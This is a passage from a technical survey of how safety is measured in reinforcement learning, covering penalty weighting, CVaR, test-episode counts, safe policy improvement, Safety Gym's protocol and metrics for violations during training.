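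(The published table also lists rewards, but they seem to contain an error. On Precipice Plunge, the reward at a weight of 0.1 is 610, while PPO earns only 243 when it ignores cost completely. Adding back the full cost after subtracting only a tenth of it would give almost exactly this result.)

The right weight also depends on the task's difficulty. In the main experiments, where the weight was always 1.0, the agent earned a reward of 28 on the easiest level of Remedy Rush, in which it collects health items and avoids poison, but only 0.01 on the two harder levels. On the easiest level of Precipice Plunge, the same weight earned a reward of 238 at a cost of 0.69, the best result of any method that met the cost limit. A penalty can therefore work very well, but Tomilin and colleagues found no general way to choose its weight except by trial and error.

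### A driving grid where return and violations come apart

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) reports both the discounted return and the number of violations for the same agents. The agent drives through a city grid from a fixed start to a fixed goal. At each step it can move in one of four directions or stop. Half the episodes take place during "school time", when pedestrians stand on the shortest route. The agent knows its position and whether it is school time.

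The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. An episode ends at the goal, at a violation or at a step limit. An agent that arrives after L steps therefore scores γ^(L−1), like the delivery robot. One that hits a pedestrian scores 0 because the episode ends before it reaches the goal. One that drives in circles until the step limit also scores 0, so the discounted return doesn't distinguish between these two failures.

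The experiments use two maps. The Large Map has 43 by 43 cells, a limit of 800 steps, a discount factor of 0.995 and a military zone that the agent must never enter. Getting round the zone takes at least 78 moves, so no agent can score above 0.68. The Stochastic Map has 23 by 23 cells, a limit of 250 steps and a discount factor of 0.99. On this map, the agent repeats its previous move with probability 0.3, whatever action it chooses, so it may be unable to brake near a pedestrian.

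Most of the agents choose among four "options", each of which drives to the next intersection in one direction. The new method adds a shield that learns to estimate the probability that an option will finish without a violation. The shield multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each option by this estimate, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the agent would otherwise be equally likely to choose either of two options that are 99% and 1% safe, the shield makes it choose the safer one 99% of the time. Ascari and colleagues train the estimator either before or during the main training.

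The experiments compare the shield with PPO without options, PPO with an older shield that looks one step ahead, PPO with options, and two variants of PPO with options. One variant adds a fixed penalty for violations. The other treats each violation as a cost of 1 and adjusts the weight on cost during training to keep the average cost near a limit. Each agent trains for 500,000 steps with ten seeds, and the violation count covers all of training.

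On the Stochastic Map, all the methods reached a nearly optimal return, but their violations differed greatly. The shield trained beforehand had 99% fewer than either the penalty or the adjustable weight, and 98% fewer than the one-step shield. The shield trained along the way had 80%, 79% and 75% fewer than the adjustable weight, the penalty and the one-step shield respectively. (The count for the first version apparently leaves out any violations that happened while its estimates were being trained.)

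The return hides this difference partly because it describes the policy at the end of training, while the violations accumulate from the start, and partly because violations are rare. A return of 0.74 corresponds to an arrival after about 31 steps, so 500,000 steps are roughly 16,000 trips. A hundred violations spread evenly over them would lower the average return by less than 0.005, no more than the typical difference between training runs.

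To choose the penalty, Ascari and colleagues tried six values with five seeds each. The figures after ± are standard errors.

| Penalty | Large Map, return | Large Map, violations | Stochastic Map, return | Stochastic Map, violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 139.9 ± 2.6 | 0.716 ± 0.009 | 112.0 ± 2.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.000 | 144.4 ± 5.8 | 0.693 ± 0.016 | 110.7 ± 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.000 | 146.9 ± 2.7 | 0.681 ± 0.016 | 110.0 ± 8.0 |
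| 0.75 | 0.000 | 139.4 ± 2.4 | 0.704 ± 0.007 | 104.3 ± 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.000 | 146.7 ± 1.8 | 0.702 ± 0.004 | 94.1 ± 4.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.000 | 144.5 ± 10.4 | 0.679 ± 0.015 | 98.6 ± 9.2 |

On the Stochastic Map, increasing the explicit penalty ninefold reduced violations by only 16%. This is less surprising given the implicit penalty: an agent that crashes already loses a delivery worth roughly 0.8, so even the largest explicit penalty only about doubles the total. The delivery robot needed a penalty of 7.3 to change its route, and Ascari and colleagues tried nothing above 1.0, so we can't rule out that a larger penalty would have worked on the Stochastic Map.

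On the Large Map, every penalty, even one of 0.1, stopped the agent from reaching the goal and led to a return of 0.000. Without a penalty, the same kind of agent solved the task consistently. A safe trip still earns about 0.6 with the penalty, while waiting for the step limit earns nothing, so the policy with the higher return under the penalty formula isn't necessarily the one the agent will find. The agent probably met pedestrians and the military zone many times before it ever found the distant goal, and learned to stay away from them before it had any reason to go further.

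They chose the penalty with the fewest violations on each map, which was 0.75 on the Large Map. This choice was close to arbitrary, because the returns were identical and the violation counts differed by little more than their standard errors.

For the adjustable weight, they tried combinations of the cost limit and of the step size that sets how fast the weight changes, with three seeds each. The Large Map gave these returns and violation counts:

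| Cost limit | Step size 0.01 | Step size 0.02 | Step size 0.05 | Step size 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.607 / 817 | 0.405 / 638 | 0.203 / 370 | 0.000 / 206 |
| 0.05 | 0.608 / 828 | 0.602 / 773 | 0.094 / 339 | 0.000 / 211 |
| 0.15 | 0.609 / 864 | 0.408 / 593 | 0.101 / 329 | 0.000 / 270 |
| 0.3 | 0.610 / 835 | 0.606 / 832 | 0.402 / 481 | 0.164 / 350 |

The intermediate returns probably come from averaging seeds that scored well with seeds that scored 0, rather than from mediocre drivers. For example, two seeds scoring about 0.607 and a third scoring 0 would give a mean of 0.405. Ascari and colleagues chose a limit of 0.05 and a step size of 0.02, which had the fewest violations among the settings that solved the task. On the Stochastic Map, all sixteen combinations solved the task, with returns of 0.703 to 0.745 and 77 to 95 violations.

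Rough estimates suggest that the penalised agents on the Large Map were no safer per trip than the chosen adjustable-weight agent, although they had about 140 violations and it had 773. The penalised agents never reached the goal, so their episodes could last up to 800 steps and they completed far fewer of them. If every episode without a violation ran to the step limit, they drove only about 750 episodes, and nearly one in five ended in a violation. The adjustable-weight agent needed about 100 steps per trip by the end, which suggests around 5,000 episodes and a violation in roughly one of six or seven.

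## Rare failures and the spread of returns

With a collision penalty of 7.33 and γ = 0.99, the two delivery routes have the same averaged discounted return, 0.676. The robot on the long route gets this return in every episode. The robot on the short route gets 0.826 in 98% of episodes and −6.70 in the 2% in which it crashes. An operator who sees only the means has no reason to prefer either robot, even though only one of them ever crashes.

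Their standard deviations differ (0 against 1.05), but this measure counts unusually good episodes the same way as unusually bad ones, and a safety assessor mostly cares about the bad ones.

### Percentiles and conditional value at risk

The 5th percentile of the returns is the lowest value that at least 5% of episodes fall at or below. For the short route it is 0.826, because collisions make up only 2% of episodes, so the short route scores higher than the long one by this measure. The short route's 1st percentile is −6.70. A percentile can therefore fail to reflect a failure that is rarer than the chosen percentage. It also doesn't depend on how bad the episodes below it are, so the 5th percentile would still be 0.826 if the penalty for a collision were a million.

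Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also known as expected shortfall, is the mean of the worst share α of episodes:

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α F⁻¹(u) du

Here F⁻¹(u) is the return at percentile 100u. We estimate CVaR from N test episodes by averaging the lowest αN returns. On the short route, the worst 5% of episodes are the 2% that end in a collision and another 3% that end in a delivery, so the CVaR is (0.02 × (−6.70) + 0.03 × 0.826) / 0.05 = −2.18.

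| Statistic | Long route | Short route |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.676 | 0.676 |
| 5th percentile | 0.676 | 0.826 |
| 1st percentile | 0.676 | −6.70 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 0.676 | −0.68 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0.676 | −2.18 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 0.676 | −6.70 |

A common shortcut replaces the integral with the mean of all outcomes at or below the percentile. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) gives the integral and treats the two as equal. They are equal when outcomes vary continuously, but not on the short route. Every episode there has a return at or below the 5th percentile of 0.826, so the shortcut averages all episodes and gives the ordinary mean, 0.676.

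The choice of α can decide a ranking, as the choice of γ can. Without the penalty, the short route has the higher mean (0.810 against 0.676) but the lower CVaR for the worst 5% (0.496 against 0.676). The two routes have equal CVaR at α = 11%. If we compute CVaR from discounted returns, a violation late in a long episode may reduce the return too little to put that episode among the worst.

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) apply CVaR to undiscounted costs, so the worst episodes are those with the highest costs. In their example, a policy has no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost of 10 is well within a budget of 25, but its CVaR for the worst 10% is 100. They also ran agents trained with five standard algorithms that try to keep the average cost within such a budget, for 100 episodes each. On three simulated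 navigation tasks, the CVaR was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget.

These CVaR figures are alarming, but the mean cost was also over budget in eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task tested, so the mean alone would have revealed a problem. The exception was CPO on one task, where the mean cost was 19 and the CVaR was 139. CPO also earned a return of only 2.9 on that task, compared with about 25 for the best agents.

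Making the constraints stricter didn't help on the navigation tasks, because the return collapsed before the CVaR came within budget. On two tasks where simulated robots had to stay under a speed limit, several methods met the CVaR budget and kept a high return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail can be controlled only when an agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. This fits their results, though they acknowledge that the navigation experiments don't isolate the cause.

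An algorithm that trains on the tail of its returns, such as the worst 5% of its episodes, gets little information from the other episodes. *BCPPO* (2026) notes that the noise in such updates can grow in inverse proportion to the tail's size.

### How many episodes it takes to see a failure

None of these statistics helps if the test contains no failures. The short route has a collision rate of 2%, so the probability of seeing no collision in twenty test episodes is 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67. The experimenter would then see twenty perfect deliveries and report 0.826 for the mean, the 5th percentile and the CVaR.

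If a robot collides in 2% of episodes, an evaluator needs to run 149 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision, because 149 is the smallest n for which 0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05. If the robot collides only once in 10,000 episodes, the evaluator needs about 30,000.

The mean return is even worse at detecting rare collisions. With no collision penalty, a collision rate of one in 10,000 lowers the short route's mean return by 0.00008. If delivery times vary as much as in the earlier four-episode example, the returns of successful episodes have a standard deviation of about 0.04, and it takes roughly 230,000 episodes even to reduce the standard error to the size of that drop.

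A huge collision penalty lowers the true mean more but doesn't make collisions more frequent in the test. At one collision in 10,000 episodes, the penalty would have to be about 1,650 to lower the short route's mean to the long route's 0.676. About nine in ten tests of 1,000 episodes would then have no collisions and give a score of 0.826. A test with one collision would give about −0.68, so hardly any test would give a score near the true mean.

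What can we conclude from a test without failures? If the failure rate is p, the probability of a clean record over n episodes is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and using ln(1−p) ≈ −p gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If an agent completes n test episodes without a failure, its failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Twenty deliveries without a collision therefore rule out only collision rates above about 15%. An operator who tolerates one collision in 200 deliveries needs about 600 collision-free deliveries to show that the agent meets that limit. The rule assumes independent episodes, a fixed policy and test conditions like those of deployment, so even a thousand clean runs in dry weather are weak evidence about the failure rate in rain.

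Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give an example with larger stakes. A car company decides that one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving, so it should deploy the car only if the accident rate is below one in 100 million miles. They point out that the company would have to test-drive the car for at least that distance. By the 3/n rule, it would need 300 million miles without an accident to be 95% confident that the rate is low enough. After 100 million, it would be only 63% confident.

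### Reading safety from the left tail

*Quasi-optimal Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions* (Li, Zhou and Zhu, 2023) uses the spread of the returns to measure the safety of agents that choose doses of medicine. Many algorithms draw the dose from a normal distribution, which gives even dangerous doses some probability. The paper's method, quasi-optimal learning, estimates the value of each dose and gives zero probability to any dose outside a near-optimal region.

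Li, Zhou and Zhu tested quasi-optimal learning in four simulated environments with γ = 0.9. For each learned policy, they ran 100 trajectories of 100 steps and plotted the distribution of discounted returns. Quasi-optimal learning had a thinner left tail than SAC, a standard algorithm that uses normal distributions. Two algorithms designed for caution, IQN and CQL, also had thin left tails. Li, Zhou and Zhu conclude that their method avoids risky actions.

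The left tail supports this conclusion only if low returns are due to harm. In just one of the four environments was the reward designed to reflect toxicity from high doses. In the others, a thin left tail shows that the rewards are consistent, not that anybody is safer. The discount also matters because, at γ = 0.9, the steps after the 44th have less than 1% of the total weight, so an overdose in the second half of a trajectory would hardly affect its return. The worst 1% of 100 trajectories is a single trajectory, so it helps that the experiment was repeated 50 times.

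Their study of real diabetes data includes a more direct test. They took the recorded states from which patients' blood glucose had moved outside the safe range of 80 to 140 mg/dL, and used a model fitted to the data to estimate how often each learned policy would have led to a safe level instead. Quasi-optimal learning did so in 82.2% of 1,000 sampled transitions, IQN in 67.3% and SAC in 44.6%. These percentages depend on the fitted model and cover only situations that had gone wrong, so they don't measure how often a patient would be safe overall. But they do measure the event a doctor cares about, whereas we couldn't tell from the returns alone whether IQN's slightly lower score for most patients reflected more dangerous readings or milder ones that lasted longer.

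### Safe policy improvement

Another line of research calls a new policy safe if it is unlikely to do worse than a known one. The known policy, or baseline, might be a doctor's usual prescription. With J as the expected discounted return, safe policy improvement requires

Pr( J(new) ≥ J(baseline) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where ζ is the loss the user will accept and 1−δ is the required confidence. The probability covers the luck of the data from which the algorithm learns. It does not refer to individual episodes.

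Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) developed a widely used algorithm of this kind, SPIBB, in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*. SPIBB learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't try anything out, so an action recorded only once or twice may look excellent by luck. To guard against this, SPIBB requires an action to appear a minimum number of times in the data for a given state. If an action appears less often, SPIBB copies the baseline's probability of taking it. It assigns the remaining probability to whichever of the other actions looks best.

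"Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping" tested SPIBB on a five-by-five grid, where a move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time and the agent earns 1 for reaching the far corner. At γ = 0.95, the baseline had an expected return of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Each of the 100,000 runs generated a dataset, trained each algorithm on it and computed the resulting policy's expected return. The paper's CVaR is the mean expected return over the worst 1% of these runs, so it measures variation between trained agents, not between one agent's episodes.

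Ordinary learning beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced a terrible policy. RaMDP, a rival method, had one of the best means, yet on small datasets its worst 1% of runs fell below the baseline. A variant of SPIBB matched RaMDP's mean and stayed above the baseline even in its worst 1% of runs. The evidence for SPIBB's safety is experimental, because this variant has no theoretical guarantee and the original version's guarantee, at a threshold of 20 recorded examples and 95% confidence, allows a loss ζ of more than 100 on a task where no return can exceed 1.

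*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) deals with environments that change over time, such as a patient whose sensitivity to insulin drifts. Its algorithm, SPIN, uses part of the data to find a candidate policy and the rest to test it. SPIN estimates how the candidate and the current policy would have performed in past episodes, extends both trends into the future, and puts confidence intervals around the forecasts. It deploys the candidate only if the candidate's interval lies entirely above the current policy's.

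In one experiment, the agent recommended products to a simulated user whose interests changed with the seasons. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the chosen policy did worse than the known safe one. The target was at most 5%.

| Method | No change | Slow change | Medium change | Fast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Forecasts, but no safety test | 9.4 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 38.6 |
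| Safety test that assumes no change | 0.0 | 19.8 | 15.3 | 11.9 |

SPIN slightly missed the target when change was faster, but the safety test helped. The test that ignores change failed most often when change was slow. Chandak and colleagues explain that rapid change makes the estimates noisier, so this test less often reaches the confidence required to replace the existing policy. They also report improvement, because an algorithm can meet the requirement perfectly by never replacing that policy. When change was slow, SPIN gained 0.28 over the safe policy, compared with 0.12 for the test that ignores change.

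### When a better return is more dangerous

A policy can pass the test for safe policy improvement and still be harmful, because the baseline it is compared with may itself be harmful. If a company's current robot takes the short route and collides in 10% of deliveries, a new one that collides in 5% raises the return from 0.744 to 0.785 and passes.

A harmless baseline doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the company starts with the long route and collisions carry no penalty. Given enough data, a switch to the short route would pass the test, because the short route has the higher expected return. A switch from the short route to the long one would fail the test as unsafe. A collision penalty above 7.3 would correct both results.

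A low return can also come from an agent that is merely slow. For example, a robot might never collide and usually deliver in 20 steps, but need 300 in the 5% of episodes when it gets stuck behind roadworks. Its CVaR for the worst 5% is 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05, far worse than the 0.496 of the robot that collides in 2% of deliveries, if collisions carry no penalty. The grid on which Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB contains no hazards, so even under the policies they call catastrophic, the agent only arrives late or never.

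The left tail indicates danger if every violation gives a lower return than any harmless episode could. For example, with a collision penalty of 7.33, a delivery robot can have a negative return only if it has collided. Safe policy improvement is also reasonable when people have good reason to trust the baseline and the reward covers the harms that matter. However, a guarantee about the mean return still allows the worst days to get worse, as the two routes with equal means show.

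Recent work on safe policy improvement partly addresses these objections. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) still defines safety by expected return, but tries to meet that definition with less data. *SNPL* (2025) lets the user name several outcomes that must not get worse. It chooses the policy with the best estimated goal value among those that pass on every outcome, and keeps the baseline if none passes.

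Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, state that SPIBB guarantees approximate improvement on a policy that its users assume to be safe, but does not guarantee safety itself. They add a shield, for which the user specifies the unsafe states. The algorithm uses the recorded data to estimate a range for the probability of each transition, then rules out actions that are too dangerous in the worst case within those ranges. In tests on four benchmarks, the shield generally improved both average and worst-case performance, particularly when data was scarce. The shield's guarantee requires the user to know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, but not the probabilities of those transitions.

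### Searching for failures

Testers can use fewer episodes by choosing situations in which the agent is likely to fail. Uesato and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 with a simulated car and a simulated humanoid that has to stay standing. The median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Its training took just under 300,000 episodes, and even a test of that length had less than a 95% chance of revealing a fall.

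The finished agent fails too rarely for the tester to learn from it what causes failures. Uesato and colleagues therefore used earlier versions of the agent, which had failed much more often during training. They trained a neural network on those failures to predict the probability of failure from the starting situation. To search for a failure, they drew many starting situations at random, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

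Finding a failure this way doesn't reveal how often failures happen in normal use. To estimate the rate, they used importance sampling, which tests risky situations more often and then gives each result less weight:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ wᵢcᵢ, where wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here cᵢ is 1 if episode i ends in failure and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the probability of its starting situation in normal use, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the test. Suppose 1% of deliveries start in fog, the robot collides in 1% of those, and it never collides in clear weather. Its overall collision rate is then one in 10,000. If half of 2,000 test episodes take place in fog, we can expect about ten collisions, each with a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The estimate is 10 × 0.02 / 2,000 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate. Random testing would take 100,000 episodes, on average, to produce ten collisions.

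The savings in the actual experiments were large:

| Aim | Random testing | Targeted testing |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, car | 1,000 episodes | 5 |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the failure rate, car | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the failure rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The first two rows give the expected number of episodes for the median of five agents. The last two give the number needed to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. The saving is smaller for estimation because the test has to cover every kind of failure, whereas a search can stop at the first. Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those 36. The version picked by targeted testing was over three times as reliable as the one picked by random testing.

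The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier versions. If training removes the old failures but leaves a new kind, the predictor may direct the tester away from it. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) similarly criticizes common search methods for usually covering only a limited part of the possible failures.

Researchers still use targeted testing for robots. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, a 2026 paper, uses importance sampling for the Go2 robot, whose baseline policy fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 episodes. Random testing would take around 2,800 episodes per failure, far too many to run on the real robot.

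Researchers now apply the same idea to language models. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) repeatedly shifts its test questions towards those that a model gets wrong. Uesato and colleagues had rejected that approach for their humanoid because its failures were too rare to learn from, but a language model's errors cluster in particular kinds of question. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, again learn from a worse version of the system. They partly reverse a model's safety training so that it fails more often, then estimate the original model's failure rate. They estimated rates down to about one in 100,000 with up to about 1,000 labelled outputs, whereas random testing can need hundreds of thousands of outputs for rates that low.

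The main technical risk is still a kind of failure that the test rarely samples. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes how these failures can receive enormous weights and ruin the estimate. A common safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the test from normal conditions. If that share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10.

This limits the damage, but the tester will still usually miss the failures. Suppose one delivery in 10,000 starts on ice and always ends in a collision, which doubles the robot's true collision rate to two in 10,000. If the tester concentrates on fog and draws only 200 of her 2,000 episodes from normal conditions, she has a 2% chance of including an icy one. In the other 98% of tests, her estimate will be about half the true rate. If she does include one, her estimate will be about 25 times too high.

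## Safety measured separately from reward

A designer can keep separate totals for reward and cost in each episode instead of subtracting a penalty. Suppose a collision has a cost of 1. At γ = 0.99, the short delivery route has a return of 0.810 and an average cost of 0.02 per episode, while the long route has a return of 0.676 and a cost of 0. The average cost is the collision rate, which cannot be calculated from a single combined score.

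### Constrained decision processes

The usual mathematical model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It adds a cost function c and a cost limit d to the ordinary decision process, and the agent's task becomes

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, where J_C(π) = E[ Σ cₜ ].

J_C(π) is the expected total cost of an episode under policy π. A policy is feasible if J_C(π) does not exceed the limit. A problem can have several cost functions, each with its own limit, so an operator could allow a robot to brush the kerb an average of five times per trip but never to touch a person.

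The operator who tolerates one collision in 200 deliveries can set d = 0.005 directly. Unlike the right penalty, this limit doesn't depend on how long the other routes are.

The best feasible policy for her robot takes the short route on a random quarter of its deliveries, which gives an average cost of 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005, exactly at the limit. Its return is 0.25 × 0.810 + 0.75 × 0.676 ≈ 0.710, compared with 0.676 for the long route alone.

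No fixed weight on the cost makes this policy the only best one. If we subtract λ times the undiscounted cost from the return, the short route is best for λ below about 6.7 and the long route is best above it. At that value, the two routes and every mixture of them tie.

Many algorithms for CMDPs nevertheless work by adjusting such a weight. These Lagrangian methods train the agent on reward minus λ times cost, raising λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. On the delivery task, λ could oscillate around 6.7. Below that value, the robot always takes the short route, whose cost of 0.02 exceeds the limit, so λ rises. Above it, the robot always takes the long route, whose cost is 0, so λ falls.

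Real agents change their behaviour more gradually, but their costs still oscillate. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared PPO-Lagrangian, which combines PPO with an adjustable weight, with CPO, which calculates a new penalty coefficient at every update. PPO-Lagrangian spent more of its training than CPO did both far above the cost limit and far below it. PPO-Lagrangian spent less time far above the limit when its weight also responded to how fast the cost was changing and how long it had been off target.

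### The case for a separate specification

Ray and colleagues object to fixed penalties and also appeal to engineering practice, where making a system safe means keeping it away from circumstances that lead to harm. A limit expresses this more naturally than trading harm off against reward.

They add that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost further does not make the system usefully safer. This is plausible for a machine that must stay below a certain temperature, but less so for a robot that might hit pedestrians. A robot that hits one person in 2,000 trips is clearly safer than one that hits one in 200, yet both satisfy a limit of 0.005 collisions per trip, so the agent has no incentive to be the safer one.

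Ray and colleagues reject definitions of safety that rely only on the return, including steady improvement, low variance, a guaranteed minimum and risk measures such as CVaR. They argue that these confuse doing the task well with doing it safely. The robot stuck behind roadworks in the previous section supports their argument, since its CVaR was very poor although it never hit anything. They also reject the idea that an agent is safe if it can undo whatever it does, because this rules out good irreversible actions too, such as handing a parcel to a customer.

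As critics of constraints point out, people can misspecify costs too. If a designer assigns a cost to collisions but not to damaging flower beds, the robot can flatten every flower bed on its route and still satisfy its constraints. Ray and colleagues also reply by suggesting that separating the "do"s from the "don't"s should make learning more efficient, because the algorithm then has a narrower set of possibilities to search. They call this a conjecture, and their experiments don't test it because all the costs are hand-written.

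The designer can still forget the flower beds when she measures cost separately, but the mistake is easier to correct. She can add a second cost with its own limit, and the old returns remain comparable with the new ones. If she added a penalty to the reward instead, every score would change.

### The Safety Gym protocol

Ray and colleagues published Safety Gym in November 2019 to give researchers a common test of constrained learning. Its three simulated robots are Point, which moves on a plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. Depending on the task, it must avoid forbidden areas, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty make 18 constrained environments, and the layout changes at random in every episode.

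Each episode in the experiments lasts 1,000 steps. A step has a cost of 1 if the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise, and the limit on total cost is 25 per episode. This keeps the scoring simple, but entering a forbidden area counts as much as hitting a gremlin, and doing both in the same step still gives a cost of 1.

The protocol has three measures, none of them discounted:

- the average return per episode;
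- the average cost per episode;
- the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the total number of training steps.

The cost rate describes the learning process, while the other two measures describe the policy at a given moment. It covers everything the agent did during training, not just its behaviour in separate tests. Earlier researchers often judged safety during training by looking for spikes in a plot of the cost or by counting unsafe events. A rate makes it easier to compare runs of different lengths, though Ray and colleagues warn that in a very long run the average can hide a bad start.

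Dividing the limit by the episode length gives a target cost rate of 25/1,000 = 0.025. Even a run that meets this target for 10 million steps, the length of training for Point and Car, contains 250,000 unsafe steps, though these do no harm in a simulator.

The cost rate works less well when episodes differ in length. A robot that collides in 2% of its 20-step deliveries has a rate of about 0.001 per step. Another robot that takes 200 steps per delivery and also collides in 2% of them has a rate about a tenth as high, although each delivery is just as risky. Safety Gym avoids the problem by giving all episodes the same length.

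To combine environments, Ray and colleagues divide each measure by the result of plain PPO, which ignores costs. For the cost per episode they first subtract the limit:

normalised violation = max(0, cost − 25) / (PPO's cost − 25).

For example, if PPO has an average cost of 65 and another agent has 45, the other agent's normalised violation is 20/40 = 0.5. An agent below the limit gets 0, so being very safe in one environment can't make up for being unsafe in another. The final results, averaged over the 18 environments and three seeds each, were:

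| Algorithm | Normalised return | Normalised violation | Normalised cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

Ranking these algorithms by return would put TRPO first, even though it had the highest average violation. The Lagrangian versions came close to staying within the limit but lost most of the return.

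Ray and colleagues were surprised that CPO exceeded the limit in virtually every Safety Gym environment. Achiam, one of the three, had introduced CPO in 2017 to enforce constraints throughout training, and it had outperformed Lagrangian methods in his earlier tests. The researchers attribute the violations to errors in CPO's approximations and infer that the new environments were harder than the old ones.

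The averages also hide how much the results differ between robots. With Point, TRPO-Lagrangian's return was 57% of PPO's and PPO-Lagrangian's was 35%. With Doggo, the figures were 5% and 0%, even though plain PPO learned to walk well enough to score highly. A low cost is weak evidence of safety when the robot hardly does its task.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and warned that better settings might exist. Later work suggests that the results also depend on the code. Ji and colleagues compared their own version of PPO-Lagrangian with the one released with Safety Gym, on a task where Point has to reach goals. Their version had a cost of 1.50 times the limit and the older one 0.77 times, so only the older one was safe.

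### Violations during training

The cost rate counts all unsafe steps equally, so it can't distinguish one long violation from many brief ones. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, illustrate this with two paths through a circular forbidden zone. The paths have similar total costs, but the longest unbroken stretch inside the zone is eight steps on the first and three on the second. Eckel and colleagues consider the second path less harmful. They also think the agent learns more from it, because it stays near the boundary and shows where the zone begins.

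Their measure is the expected maximum consecutive cost, or EMCC:

1. For each episode, find the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost, and divide it by the length of the episode.
2. Take the largest of these values among the episodes in one rollout, which is a batch of experience collected before the policy changes.
3. Average these maxima over the rollouts in one part of training.

For 50-step episodes, the two paths would score 0.16 and 0.06. Eckel and colleagues report the measure separately for each third of training, so that good behaviour later on can't hide an unsafe start. They also compute a CVaR version that averages only the worst rollouts.

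EMCC suits harms that build up, such as overheating or speeding, better than it suits collisions. A robot that hits eight people, pausing after each, has a longest run of one unsafe step, while one that leans against a wall for eight steps has a run of eight.

Rollout size may also bias comparisons between algorithms. Some algorithms in the experiments collected ten or twenty episodes between updates, and others collected one. If each such batch counts as one rollout, EMCC takes the worst of ten or more episodes for the first group but uses a single episode for the second. Suppose every agent has a long violation in 10% of its episodes. A batch of ten will contain at least one about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so the algorithms with larger batches will look more dangerous even though their agents have long violations equally often.

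Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, measure how far an agent exceeds its limit while learning. CRAX is a set of eight simulated robot tasks that run on graphics processors, which makes it cheap to train each method for 500 million steps with ten seeds. The limit is again 25 per episode. Their cumulative violation is the average over training of

max(cost per episode − 25, 0) / 25.

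A cumulative violation of 0.5 means that the agent exceeded the limit by an average of 12.5 per episode. Episodes below the limit do not offset episodes above it, as they do in the cost rate. Suppose an agent has a cost of 50 per episode for the first half of training and 0 for the second half, with 1,000 steps per episode. Its cost rate is 0.025, equal to the target, but its cumulative violation is 0.5.

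Tomilin and colleagues compared four constrained methods at the easiest level of each task. In Humanoid Velocity, a two-legged robot has to move forward without breaking a speed limit. All four met the cost limit of 25 per episode at the end of training, but three had exceeded it while learning. The worst was P3O, which raises its penalty when the agent breaks the constraint. It exceeded the limit by more than 25 per episode, averaged over training. The fourth method, FOCOPS, never exceeded the limit, but it barely learned the task.

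P3O learned faster than the two Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks and had the highest average learning speed, but it had the largest cumulative violation on all but one task. Plain PPO-Lagrangian and the version with the more responsive weight finished with similar results, but the responsive version had less violation on every task where either had any.

In two of the eight tasks, no method ever exceeded the limit, not even PPO, which ignores costs. At that level of difficulty, these tasks measure performance but hardly test safety.

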